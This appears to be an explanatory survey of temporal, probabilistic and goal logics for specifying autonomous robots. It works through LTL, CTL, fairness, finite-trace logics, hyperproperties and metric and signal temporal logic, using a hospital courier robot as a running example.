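# Temporal, probabilistic and goal logics for specifying autonomous systems under uncertainty

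## What it means to specify an autonomous system in logic

Temporal, probabilistic and goal logics are formal languages for stating what an autonomous system must do. Temporal logics describe behaviour over time, such as what has to come first, what must never happen and what must be finished by a deadline. Probabilistic logics add how likely such behaviour is, and goal logics add what the system believes and what it is trying to achieve. Computer scientists introduced some of the best-established temporal logics to specify and check programs, and roboticists later adopted them to describe how a machine should move. A specification consists of one or more formulas that the system's behaviour must satisfy. Because these formulas are written in a formal language, a program can check whether the behaviour satisfies them or construct behaviour that does.

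Engineers in industry still commonly write requirements in careful prose, according to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023), but prose leaves room for interpretation. For example, a German traffic rule forbids drivers who change lanes to overtake from endangering anyone behind them, and the researchers who translated it into logic first had to decide what "endangering" means. Length is another difficulty. The Rules of the Air for pilots run to some 15,000 words. A team that wanted to check a pilotless aircraft's control system against them formalised three short passages, and Sogokon and colleagues think that formalising the whole text would be impractical.

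### Formulas, models and traces

A logic has a grammar, which determines which strings of symbols count as formulas, and a semantics, which determines when each formula is true. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a paper on translating English into temporal logic, describes the structure that specification logics share. The simplest formulas are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is in the ward". "And", "or" and "not" join these propositions, and each logic adds its own operators, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, "eventually ward" is true of a run if "ward" is true at some moment in it. The truth of a longer formula depends only on the truth of its parts, so a program can work it out piece by piece.

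A formula is true or false of a model, which is a mathematical description of the states a system can be in and how it moves between them. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe the classical kind, the transition system. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a list of which states each action can lead to from each state, the possible starting states, and a labelling of each state with the atomic propositions true there. A trace is a finite or infinite sequence of states that the system passes through. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions. It also has a policy, a rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed so far.

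For example, a hospital courier robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward, and it chooses between two routes at the pharmacy.

| State | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Short route | Ward 0.90, blocked 0.08, crash 0.02 |
| Pharmacy | Long route | Ward 0.70, back at the pharmacy 0.30 |
| Blocked | Return | Pharmacy, in one step |
| Ward, crash | None | Final |

One policy is to always take the short route, which gives the trace (pharmacy, blocked, pharmacy, ward) a probability of 0.08 × 1 × 0.90 = 0.072. Another is to always take the long route. A third is to take the short route until the robot finds it blocked and only the long route after that, which requires the robot to remember whether it has found the short route blocked.

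People who run a hospital might want several different kinds of thing from this robot:

- **Order.** After meeting a blocked corridor, the robot goes back to the pharmacy before it enters the ward.
- **Deadline.** The robot is in the ward within three steps.
- **Probability.** The chance that the robot reaches the ward without crashing is at least 0.95.
- **Belief.** The robot takes the short route only if it believes that the corridor is clear.
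- **Goal.** The robot keeps the goal of delivering the medicine until it has delivered it or believes that delivery is impossible.

A single trace is enough to check the order and the deadline. The 0.95 probability requirement applies to the whole distribution of traces that a policy produces, since any one trace either contains a crash or does not. The requirements about belief and goal need a richer model, because the four states above record only where the robot is, not what it believes or is trying to do.

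### Safety and liveness

Requirements on traces divide further, by how a violation comes to light. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of infinite traces, namely those that meet the requirement. (A run that stops becomes infinite by repeating its last state, so a delivered courier stays in "ward" for ever.) Their two definitions are short:

- *P* is a safety property if every trace outside *P* has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
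- *P* is a liveness property if every finite stretch whatever has some continuation that puts the whole trace in *P*.

"The robot never crashes" is a safety property, because once a trace contains a crash, no later state can undo the violation. "The robot eventually reaches the ward" is a liveness property, because any finite trace can be extended to one in which the robot reaches the ward. This holds even for a trace that contains a crash, since the definition covers all sequences of states, including those the model rules out. The classification therefore depends only on the requirement, not on the system that has to meet it. "The robot reaches the ward within three steps" is a safety property, even though it demands that something good happen, because three steps without reaching the ward violate it permanently.

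Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. "No crash until the robot reaches the ward, and it does reach it" combines one of each. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property *P* is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property contains all traces that never pass a point of no return, after which no continuation is in *P*. The liveness property contains the traces in *P* together with those that do pass such a point. Only the traces in *P* belong to both sets. The second set is a liveness property because every finite stretch has a continuation in it. If the stretch is already past a point of no return, any continuation is in the set, and otherwise some continuation is in *P*.

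The distinction matters because safety and liveness call for different proofs. To prove safety, one shows that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. To prove liveness, one needs a measure of the remaining distance to the goal that cannot keep decreasing forever. Industry uses the term "safety" more loosely. Sogokon and colleagues point out that "safety-critical" requirements in practice can include reaching a target state, which is a liveness property, or the absence of oscillations.

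### Four questions about a formula

*Model checking* uses an algorithm to decide whether a model satisfies a formula. In the classical method, a program explores every possible run, and if it finds one that violates the formula, it returns that run as a counterexample. When the courier has both routes open, the counterexample to "never crash" has two states, pharmacy and then crash.

A formula is *satisfiable* if at least one model satisfies it. Checking satisfiability catches requirements that cannot all hold together. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Singapore's driving handbooks, one of which suggests a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, while the other forbids crossing a solid double white line. In a narrow lane, a car cannot pass a badly parked vehicle without breaking one or the other.

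*Synthesis* means constructing a policy that makes the formula true, or showing that none exists. Always taking the long route satisfies "never crash", but it can violate an added requirement to "eventually reach the ward". The long route can lead back to the pharmacy, so the model contains a trace that keeps returning there for ever. A purely temporal reading ignores probabilities and must reject the policy because of this trace. Most people would accept the policy, since the chance of *n* returns in a row is 0.30 to the power *n*, which is below 3 per cent for three returns and approaches zero as *n* grows.

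*Runtime monitoring* checks a formula against the trace of a running system. Because a monitor has seen only a finite part of the trace, it needs a third verdict besides "true" and "false". In *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), the monitor returns "true" if every continuation of that part satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" otherwise. The verdict for "never crash" is "unknown" until a crash makes it "false". The verdict for "every request is eventually followed by a delivery" is always "unknown", because old requests can still be met and a new one can still go unanswered.

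Unlike the other methods, monitoring checks what the real robot does, though it may report a crash only after the robot has crashed. The other methods check a model, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress that a formal guarantee applies to the model and not to the actual system. If the short route really ends in a crash five times in a hundred, a proof that assumes a crash probability of 0.02 is still correct, but it is of little use to the hospital.

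### What the answers cost

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, as distinct from the cost of running some particular algorithm; the chapter *Computational Complexity*, in a textbook on temporal logics, draws the line in this way. With *n* for the size of the input, the terms are these:

- **P**: solvable in time that grows as a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.
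- **PSPACE**: solvable with an amount of memory that grows as a polynomial in *n*, though the time may grow exponentially.
- **EXPTIME**: solvable in exponential time, of the order of 2 to the power *n*, or to the power of some polynomial in *n*.
- **2EXPTIME**: solvable in doubly exponential time, with a second exponential in the exponent. At *n* = 10 a single exponential gives 1,024 and a double one a number of 309 digits.
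- **Undecidable**: no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however long it runs.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it is in the class and at least as hard as everything else there.

Model checking and satisfiability can differ greatly in complexity for the same logic. CTL (computation tree logic) expresses what holds on some or all futures from a state. According to Kupferman (1995), in *Augmenting Branching Temporal Logics with Existential Quantification over Atomic Propositions*, model checking for CTL takes linear time, while satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete. For the more expressive CTL\*, the two problems are PSPACE-complete and 2EXPTIME-complete, respectively. LTL (linear temporal logic) expresses properties of single traces. *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases* (Demri and Schnoebelen, 2002) gives both problems as PSPACE-complete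 for LTL.

The gap in difficulty between checking a formula against a given model and deciding whether any model satisfies it (satisfiability) is widest for PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), which puts thresholds on the probability of a temporal property. Researchers routinely use the tool PRISM to check PCTL formulas against models of robots, and *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) describes several cases. But *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (Chodil and Kučera, 2025) proved that PCTL satisfiability, an open question for more than 30 years, is "highly undecidable", which makes it far harder than deciding whether a program halts. Part of the difficulty is that some satisfiable PCTL formulas have only infinite models, which a search through finite models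 would miss.

In LTL monitoring, computing the exact three-way verdict on a finite trace is PSPACE-complete, according to *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018). The same paper offers a weaker truth rule that takes polynomial time but fails to recognise formulas that are true on every trace or false on every trace. Another option is to compile the formula into a monitor in advance, but the standard construction can produce a monitor doubly exponential in the size of the formula, according to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025).

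Kupferman describes a natural trade-off: the more expressive a logic is, the more computation its model checking requires. The complexity results for CTL and CTL\* follow this pattern. LTL fits it less well, because CTL\* contains LTL, yet model checking for both is in the same complexity class. The extra expressiveness of CTL\* instead makes satisfiability harder to decide than it is for LTL.

In practice, the size of the model is often a bigger problem than the formula. Adding ten doors that may each be open or shut to the courier's hospital increases the number of states from four to 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096. One team cited by Luckcuck and colleagues needed about ten gigabytes of memory to verify each safety property of a domestic assistant robot.

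### Matching the logic to the system

In *Verifiable Autonomy*, a set of tutorial slides from the University of Liverpool, Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis recommend choosing a logic close to the system's key concepts. They match concepts to logics as follows.

| Feature of the system | Family of logic |
|---|---|
| Dynamic and communicating | Temporal logics |
| Managing information | Logics of knowledge |
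| Autonomous | Logics of motivation |
| Situated in an environment | Logics of belief, contextual logics |
| Timed | Real-time temporal logics |
| Uncertain | Probabilistic logics |
| Cooperative | Cooperation and coalition logics |

By their definition, a merely adaptive system adjusts itself to feedback, whereas an autonomous one decides based on its own beliefs and motivations, so a specification of its decisions has to mention both. Sogokon and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who wants to treat an autonomous system like a human operator may need to reason about the system's beliefs to judge whether an action was justified.

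Few systems fit a single row of the table. The courier has deadlines, uncertain outcomes and beliefs about a corridor. Fisher and Dennis expect realistic cases to need several logics at once, and their sample requirement about a patient and a helper robot does. The table shows what one might want to express, but not how hard each logic is to use. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues advise picking the model most appropriate for the application, not simply the most expressive one, which is also useful advice for choosing a logic.

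*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) shows which logics researchers have used to specify robots. A search of IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar for work from 2007 to 2024 returned 20,764 results. Removing duplicates, filtering by keyword and reviewing the remaining papers reduced these to 181. Of these, 90 specify the required properties in temporal logic and another 21 in probabilistic temporal logic. Seventeen fall under "other logics", and the published counts do not show how many of those deal with belief or goals.

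The survey by Azaiez and colleagues follows an earlier one by Luckcuck and colleagues, who looked through five pages of Google Scholar results per query in May 2018, considered 156 papers and kept 63. Of these, 27 specify properties in temporal logic. This figure and the later survey's 90 of 181 do not establish a trend, because the categories differ. The earlier figure includes probabilistic temporal logics, as well as work on pilotless aircraft that extended LTL with an agent's beliefs. Azaiez and colleagues also searched more sources with broader terms, and they warn that comparison is not straightforward.

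The counts are decent evidence that temporal logic is workable, since many teams have specified robots in it and got results, but they are poor evidence that it suits robots better than the alternatives. Azaiez and colleagues included model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving in their search terms, and concede that this may have favoured papers using those methods. Of the 181 papers, 130 use model checking, which is usually paired with temporal logic. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that temporal logic may be popular because its model checkers are popular and easy to use. If they are right, the counts partly reflect which tools are available, and a logic that expressed the courier's beliefs perfectly would still appear in almost no papers until it had a good model checker.

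## Order and possibility over time: linear and branching temporal logic

The temporal logics that engineers use to specify robots are either linear or branching. In a linear logic each moment has one future, while in a branching logic a moment may have several, as Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (1999) explain in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking*. The choice between them determines which requirements on the courier one can write down.

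### LTL: every trace on its own

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) as a specification language in 1977. Its formulas describe infinite traces, whose positions run 0, 1, 2 and so on. A proposition such as "ward" is true at position *i* if the state there carries that label, and ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) have their usual meanings. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues define the temporal operators in this way:

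| Formula | Reading | True at position *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at position *i* + 1 |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some position *j* ≥ *i*, and φ at every position from *i* up to but not including *j* |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at some position *j* ≥ *i* |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at every position *j* ≥ *i* |

A trace satisfies a formula that is true at position 0, and a model satisfies a formula if all its traces do. Several requirements on the courier then take one line each:

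- G ¬crash: the robot never crashes.
- ¬crash U ward: the robot reaches the ward and does not crash on the way.
- G (blocked → (¬ward U pharmacy)): after meeting a blocked corridor, the robot goes back to the pharmacy before it enters the ward.
- ward ∨ X (ward ∨ X (ward ∨ X ward)): the robot is in the ward within three steps.
- GF ward: the robot is in the ward infinitely often.
- FG ward: from some point on, the robot is in the ward for good.

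The order of F and G matters. A robot that shuttles between pharmacy and ward for ever satisfies GF ward but not FG ward.

A model satisfies an LTL formula only if the formula is true of every trace, so a model can fail both a formula and its negation. With both routes open, the courier satisfies neither G ¬crash nor F crash, because some traces contain a crash and others do not. LTL therefore cannot directly state that a crash is possible, since F crash means that a crash occurs on every trace.

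### CTL: some futures or all of them

Computation tree logic (CTL) adds two path quantifiers, A for "on every path from here" and E for "on some path from here". Its formulas are true or false at a state, not along a trace. In the grammar that Farzan (2020) reproduces in *CSC410* from the standard textbook by Baier and Katoen, every X, F, G or U must come directly after an A or an E. AF ward means that the robot reaches the ward on every path, and EF crash means that it crashes on at least one. AG (blocked → AX pharmacy) means that whenever the corridor is blocked, the robot is always back at the pharmacy in the next step.

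Quantifiers also nest. AG EF ward means that from every state the robot can get into, it can still reach the ward. The formula is false when both routes are open, because the robot can crash and would then never reach the ward, but it becomes true if the hospital closes the short route.

Farzan's slides illustrate what the quantifiers add with a textbook example of two drinks machines. After payment, the first machine enters a state from which it may dispense either soda or beer. The second blocks one of its two selection buttons as soon as the customer has paid, so its next state already determines which drink comes out. Both machines produce the same traces of "pay", "soda" and "beer", so no LTL formula can tell them apart. The CTL formula AG (pay → AX (EX soda ∧ EX beer)) is true of the first machine and false of the second.

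The proof that AG EF ward lies beyond LTL uses the same idea. Gordon gives it in lecture slides with two small models. One matches the courier with only the long route open, where the robot in the pharmacy either goes to the ward or stays in the pharmacy. The other corresponds to a robot locked in the pharmacy, whose only trace is "pharmacy" for ever. The unlocked robot also has that trace, so any LTL formula true of all the unlocked robot's traces is true of the locked robot. But AG EF ward is true of the unlocked robot and false of the locked one, so no LTL formula is equivalent to it. More generally, removing traces from a model can never make a true LTL formula false, but it can make a formula about possibility, such as AG EF ward, false.

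CTL has a gap of its own, at "eventually always". Gordon's example, moved to the hospital, has a robot that waits in the pharmacy for as long as it likes, crosses an open courtyard once and then stays in the ward. On every trace the robot is indoors from some point on, so FG indoors is true. In CTL each operator needs a quantifier, and the obvious choices both go wrong:

- AF AG indoors is too strong. It demands that every trace reach a state from which all futures stay indoors. The robot that waits for ever never reaches such a state, because it could still step into the courtyard at any moment.
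- AF EG indoors is too weak. Suppose the robot can also return from the courtyard to the pharmacy. A robot that goes back and forth for ever violates FG indoors, yet AF EG indoors is true from the start, since in the pharmacy the robot could always choose to stay put.

Two failed candidates do not prove that every CTL formula fails, and Gordon warns that the full proof is tricky. The usual proof constructs, for each length *n*, a pair of models that no CTL formula of length *n* or less can distinguish, although FG p is true of one and false of the other. Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking*, lists LTL and CTL as incomparable, meaning that each can express properties that the other cannot.

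CTL\* removes CTL's restriction on where the quantifiers A and E go, so they may stand before any combination of temporal operators. A (FG indoors) and AG EF ward are both CTL\* formulas, and so is "A (FG indoors) or AG EF ward", which Gordon notes neither LTL nor CTL can express. Every LTL formula φ can be written in CTL\* as A φ.

### Deciding an LTL formula

A model usually has infinitely many infinite traces, so a checker cannot go through them one by one. The standard method instead looks for a single trace that violates the requirement. For example, a checker could test the courier with both routes open against G (blocked → F ward), which requires that the robot always eventually reaches the ward after meeting a blocked corridor.

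A bad trace satisfies the negated formula, F (blocked ∧ G ¬ward), which means that the corridor is blocked at some point and the robot never reaches the ward from then on.

**Büchi automaton for the negation.** A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads infinite traces. It accepts a trace if some run on it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. This formula needs only two states, "waiting" and "committed", and only "committed" is accepting. In "waiting", the automaton can read any input and stay there. When it reads "blocked", it can also move to "committed", which represents a guess that the robot will never reach the ward. In "committed", it can continue only while "ward" is false, so the run ends if the guess is wrong.

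In the general construction of such automata, each state is a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace has to satisfy. The construction unfolds "until" one step at a time, using the rule that φ U ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ U ψ is true at the next position. This rule alone would allow runs that keep requiring φ U ψ without ψ ever becoming true, so the acceptance condition excludes them. Because the states are sets of subformulas, a formula with *n* subformulas can need about 2ⁿ states.

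The checker forms the product of the model and the automaton by running them in step, so each product state pairs a model state with an automaton state. Here the product has seven reachable states: "waiting" paired with each of the courier's four states, and "committed" paired with pharmacy, blocked and crash.

The checker then searches the product for an accepting loop, meaning one that contains an accepting state. From (blocked, committed) the robot returns to (pharmacy, committed). If it then takes the long route and has to turn back, it ends up at the same pair again. This loop is accepting, so the requirement fails, and the counterexample is "pharmacy, blocked, then pharmacy for ever". If the search had found no accepting loop, there would be no bad trace, because a finite product that has an accepting run always has one that ends by repeating a loop.

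A counterexample to a liveness property has the shape of a lasso, a finite stem followed by a loop (teaching slides, Institute for Applied Information Processing and Communications, Graz, 2023).

### Deciding a CTL formula

A CTL checker labels each state with the subformulas true there, starting with the smallest subformulas, and needs no automaton. For EF ward, Gordon's procedure marks the states where "ward" is true, then repeatedly marks every state with at least one marked successor until nothing changes. In the courier's model, it marks the ward, then the pharmacy, then the blocked corridor, and stops without marking the crash.

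AG EF ward fails in every state from which the robot can reach an unmarked state. The checker works backwards from the crash and finds that the pharmacy and the blocked corridor can both lead there, so the formula is true only in the ward. Since the robot starts in the pharmacy, the model does not satisfy the formula. For CTL\*, Katoen describes a method that combines the two approaches. The checker works from the inside out, replaces each inner state formula with a new proposition that labels the states where it holds, and treats what remains as an LTL problem.

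### What the checks cost

Katoen's summary puts the running times next to the complexity classes:

| | CTL | LTL | CTL\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking, time | model size × formula length | model size × exponential in formula length | model size × exponential in formula length |
| Model checking, complete for | P | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Satisfiability, complete for | EXPTIME | PSPACE | 2EXPTIME |

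According to slides from RWTH Aachen, the exponential running time of LTL model checking comes from a single step, constructing the automaton from the formula. The subsequent search takes time proportional to the size of the product of the automaton and the model. Since most requirements are short and most models are large, the exponential step is often less of a problem than one would expect from the table.

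CTL's advantage in model-checking time assumes that the CTL and LTL formulas are equally long. Katoen gives a counterexample based on the Hamiltonian path problem, which asks whether some route visits each of *n* places exactly once. An LTL formula of polynomial length can state that no such route exists. The obvious CTL formula lists every possible order of the places, and ten places have 3,628,800 orders. A CTL formula of polynomial length would let CTL model checking solve the problem in polynomial time, which is possible only if P equals NP. Computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm for the problem exists.

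Moshe Vardi, who developed much of the automata method, concludes that the computational advantage of branching time is "perhaps illusory". In a later paper, he calls CTL unintuitive and hard to use, but also argues that LTL is not expressive enough. His criticisms of branching time are good reasons to write most requirements in LTL, but no LTL formula can express AG EF ward.

### State explosion

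All three running times grow with the size of the model, and each added robot or door multiplies the number of states. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues combine two components by pairing their states, so two couriers with four states each have 16 joint states. Computer scientists call this growth "state explosion".

Several techniques raise this limit. Symbolic model checking, which Gordon describes, represents sets of states as binary decision diagrams (compact graphs of yes-or-no tests) instead of listing the states. On-the-fly methods generate only the parts of the product that the search reaches. Kupferman and colleagues showed that for programs made of concurrent parts, CTL and CTL\* checking needs memory only polynomial in the size of the program's description, while standard labelling needs memory on the scale of the exponentially larger set of joint states.

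Faster hardware also helps, within limits. Perera (2026), in *TLA+ Model Checking 4,600× Faster on a GPU*, compiled specifications into code for a graphics card. On a model of a protocol for committing database transactions with three participants, this cut the search time from 4 hours 40 minutes with the standard checker to 3.65 seconds. The state counts matched wherever both checkers finished. But each additional courier multiplies the number of states by four, so a 4,600-fold speed-up lets us check about six more couriers in the same time.

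A deductive proof avoids the enumeration and covers every number of participants at once, whereas a model checker covers only the configuration it is given, such as three nodes. According to Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a blog post by one of the benchmark's authors, almost nobody wrote such proofs in practice because they take so much expertise. Language models have begun to change that. The best model proved 44.3 per cent of the benchmark's 70 hardest proof targets.

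### Fairness

When only the long route is open, every trace reaches the ward except the one in which the robot keeps turning back forever. That trace has probability zero, but it is enough to make F ward fail.

The usual repair is a fairness assumption, which excludes traces that postpone a possible step for ever. Two kinds are common:

- *Weak fairness*: a step that stays possible without interruption eventually happens.
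- *Strong fairness*: a step that becomes possible again and again eventually happens.

Weak fairness is enough on the long route, since the robot can move from the pharmacy to the ward at any time. The assumption is FG pharmacy → GF ward, which means that if the robot eventually stays in the pharmacy forever, it must also visit the ward infinitely often. The trace in which the robot never leaves the pharmacy violates this assumption, so the model satisfies the combined formula (FG pharmacy → GF ward) → F ward.

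Reopening the short route makes weak fairness too weak. A robot that alternates forever between the pharmacy and a blocked corridor keeps leaving the pharmacy, and it cannot enter the ward directly from the corridor, so weak fairness does not require it to reach the ward. Excluding this trace requires strong fairness, GF pharmacy → GF ward. Neither version excludes traces that end in a crash, and neither should, because a crashed robot is not merely putting off its arrival.

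CTL cannot express strong fairness, which CTL\* can write as A (GF pharmacy → GF ward): every path that visits the pharmacy infinitely often also visits the ward infinitely often. Gordon asks what is wrong with the CTL formula AG AF pharmacy → AG AF ward. It requires infinitely many ward visits on every path only if every path visits the pharmacy infinitely often, instead of checking each path separately. In the long-route model, some paths end in the ward, so the robot does not return to the pharmacy infinitely often on every path. The "if" part is therefore false, and the formula is true without constraining anything. Because CTL cannot express the condition, CTL checkers build fairness into the algorithm, so that A and E range only over fair paths.

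In a model as small as the courier's, the assumption is hardly weaker than the conclusion. Assumptions like this become useful in larger models, where a few of them about single steps can guarantee a goal many steps away. Assumptions about the surroundings work the same way. In an example from Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, a robot must visit one region infinitely often and go to another whenever it receives a signal to park. It must do this only if the signal is absent infinitely often, because a permanent signal could make the task impossible.

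A fairness assumption is still a claim about the hospital that the checker does not test. If a lift on the long route breaks down permanently, the proof no longer applies. Fairness also sets no deadline, so a robot that returns ten thousand times before arriving still satisfies the assumption.

### Tasks that end

LTL traces never end, but plans, logs and work shifts are finite, and a delivery is over when the medicine arrives. One can extend a finite trace by repeating its last state for ever, but many researchers simply read LTL formulas over finite traces. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examined how this affects the formulas' meaning.

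Finite-trace LTL has the same grammar as standard LTL, and most rules change only in that the trace has a last position. The exception is "next", because X φ is true only if a next position exists and φ is true there. At the last position, X ward and X ¬ward are therefore both false, and the formula ¬X true holds only there.

Some familiar formulas change meaning on finite traces. GF ward requires that, at every position, the robot is in the ward then or later. Nothing follows the last position, so the formula means only that the trace ends in the ward. FG ward means the same. A patrol requirement such as GF pharmacy ∧ GF ward makes sense for a robot that runs for ever, but on a finite trace it requires the robot to finish in both places at once.

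Other formulas become more useful on finite traces. "Every request is eventually followed by a delivery" keeps its meaning, and a monitor no longer has to return "unknown" indefinitely. If the trace ends with the shift, any request still open then violates the formula.

Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for both LTL and finite-trace LTL. De Giacomo and Vardi show that a logic can be more expressive than finite-trace LTL without moving satisfiability to a higher complexity class. Their logic LDL_f puts regular expressions inside temporal operators, so it can express properties that finite-trace LTL cannot, such as that a delivery takes an even number of steps, and it is still PSPACE-complete. Smith and Vardi (2025), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, use finite automata in place of the regular expressions and also keep satisfiability in PSPACE.

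None of these extensions lets a linear logic express what could happen. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that a linear formula can require an action's precondition to be true whenever the action happens. It cannot require the action to be available whenever its precondition is true, because linear logics describe only the runs that happen.

### What single traces leave out

One can verify a property only if one can state it, so this limit became a practical matter in September 2026, when many programmers first heard of temporal logic. TLA+ is a specification language that Leslie Lamport built on a linear temporal logic, and its model checker is called TLC. Boris Cherny, the inventor of the coding tool Claude Code, reported using the language model Opus 5.5 to model parts of a software kit in TLA+ and the proof language Lean. His post had about a million views within days, according to *The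 internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026). In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Hillel Wayne (2026), who has long taught the language, welcomed the attention but called it nonsense to expect formal methods to solve the problems of AI-written software once and for all.

Some of the gaps Wayne lists are specific to TLA+. LTL can easily express "Once someone presses the power button, the computer turns on within ten steps" with nested X operators, but TLA+ has no native way to state it. Repeating a state in the trace does not change whether a TLA+ formula is true, so a formula cannot count steps directly. The workaround is to add an auxiliary variable that records the history and state an ordinary "always" property of that variable.

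Wayne's larger point is that TLA+ can only check whether a property is true of each trace separately, so it can't check properties that involve what is possible, comparisons between traces or statistics. The same limit applies to every linear temporal logic.

**Possibility.** "I can always shut down the computer" means that shutdown is always possible, even if nobody ever does it. It has the same form as AG EF ward, and a designer might well want this property for the courier, with a nurse controlling the switch. *What TLA+ Can't Check* (2023), an earlier issue of Wayne's newsletter Computer Things, describes a well-known trick for the simpler problem of checking whether the system can reach a given state at all. The engineer asserts that the state never occurs and runs the checker, and any "counterexample" is a trace that reaches it. Checking two states this way takes two separate runs,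 and the trick cannot check whether a state is reachable from everywhere.

The newsletter attributes such limits to the trade-off between expressiveness and checkability. That is right for hyperproperties, but it does not explain this gap. In *Can we have reachability properties in TLA⁺?*, Helwer (2026) replies to Wayne that TLC could check "always possible" with one more pass. After exploring all the states, it would search backwards from those that satisfy the property and report any states that search did not reach. This is the CTL labelling of EF ward, and it takes linear time. TLC does not do this yet, and a recent beta feature checks only whether some trace from a starting state ever satisfies the property.

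Helwer also explains Lamport's unusual use of fairness to reason about possibility in a linear logic. Suppose that, under a fairness assumption, every finite opening stretch of a trace has at least one fair continuation, and every fair trace visits the ward infinitely often. Then from wherever the robot is, some continuation leads to the ward. The assumption FG pharmacy → GF ward meets both conditions for the long route, but it fails for the robot behind the locked door because it rules out that robot's only trace. This does not contradict the proof that LTL cannot express AG EF ward, because the condition on opening stretches is a separate fact about the model and not part of the formula.

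**Comparisons between traces.** *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) defines a property as something true or false of one execution, and a hyperproperty as something true or false of a set of executions. Wayne gives the example of a phone whose energy-saving mode should never use more power than its normal mode. Refuting this requires two traces with the same actions, one in each mode. Many security requirements are also hyperproperties.

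A common workaround is self-composition. The engineer runs two copies of the phone side by side in one model, gives both the same actions, and checks the ordinary property that the copy in energy-saving mode has never used more power than the other. This leads to state explosion again, since two copies of the 4,096-state hospital with ten doors have up to 16,777,216 joint states.

Requirements that also involve "there exists" are harder. Suppose the hospital wants nobody watching the corridors to be able to tell whether the robot carries morphine. It cannot require identical movements on every run, because the robot sometimes has to turn back even when the medicine is the same, but it can require that for every trace with morphine there is a trace without it on which the robot makes the same movements. Lamport and Schneider extend self-composition to requirements of this "for all, there exists"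 form, and report that every published hyperproperty they found has this form, apart from those that involve probability. They also warn that a hyperproperty can be true of a design and false of a more detailed version with fewer traces. For example, if the more detailed version left out the traces without morphine, an observer could tell that the robot carries morphine, even though the robot does nothing the original design didn't allow.

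HyperLTL, an extension of LTL from 2014, states such requirements directly. It puts quantifiers over traces in front of an LTL formula and marks each proposition with its trace:

∀π ∃π′: morphine(π) → (¬morphine(π′) ∧ G (place(π) = place(π′)))

Model checking remains PSPACE-complete in the length of the formula, as for LTL, when all the quantifiers are of one kind. Each switch between "for all" and "there exists" can add another exponential, so no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the complexity of model checking for the whole logic. Satisfiability is undecidable. The added expressiveness makes these problems much harder, and most of the difficulty comes from alternating the quantifiers rather than from comparing traces.

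**Statistics.** An average response time below 10 milliseconds is also a hyperproperty. Wayne observes that one slow trace does not refute it, because that trace may be an outlier. In *Breaking the limits of TLA+ model checking*, Wayne works around some limits of TLC by treating the state space as a directed graph. Computer Things describes exporting that graph to analysis software, which can check any property that someone can write a graph algorithm for. The exported graph shows where each step can lead but not how often, so checking the courier's requirement of a 0.95 chance of reaching the ward without a crash requires probabilities in the model itself.

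## Deadlines and measured quantities: metric and signal temporal logic

The formula F ward is true of a courier robot that delivers an antibiotic in two minutes and of one that takes two weeks. Because it is a liveness property, no recording of a late robot can refute it. Nested X operators can limit the number of steps, but the steps in the courier's model have no fixed duration. Crossing a clear corridor might take 40 seconds, and waiting for a lift might take five minutes. Specifying delivery within ten minutes therefore requires a logic that can express durations.

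### Time windows and thresholds

Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Ron Koymans introduced in 1990, puts a time window on each temporal operator:

- φ U[a,b] ψ is true at time *t* if ψ is true at some time *t*′ between *t* + *a* and *t* + *b*, and φ is true from *t* until *t*′.
- F[a,b] φ is true if φ is true at some time in the window.
- G[a,b] φ is true if φ is true at every time in the window.

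An operator without a window covers the whole future, as in LTL. With time in seconds, the ward's requirement becomes G (request → F[0,600] ward). Like the three-step deadline, this is a safety property, so a monitor can return "false" once a request has waited longer than 600 seconds.

MTL's propositions are still either true or false. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL) for signals, which are quantities that have a value at every moment. Its simplest formulas compare a signal with a constant, so G (distance > 0.5) requires the robot to stay more than half a metre from people.

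A formula can also combine time windows with thresholds. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, give the example of a circuit signal that must settle below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and stay there for at least 300. A hospital might want the same pattern for a robot's emergency stop: G (stop → F[0,1] G[0,5] (speed < 0.05)). Within a second of the stop signal, the robot must slow to less than 0.05 metres per second and stay that slow for five seconds.

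### The cost of exact timing

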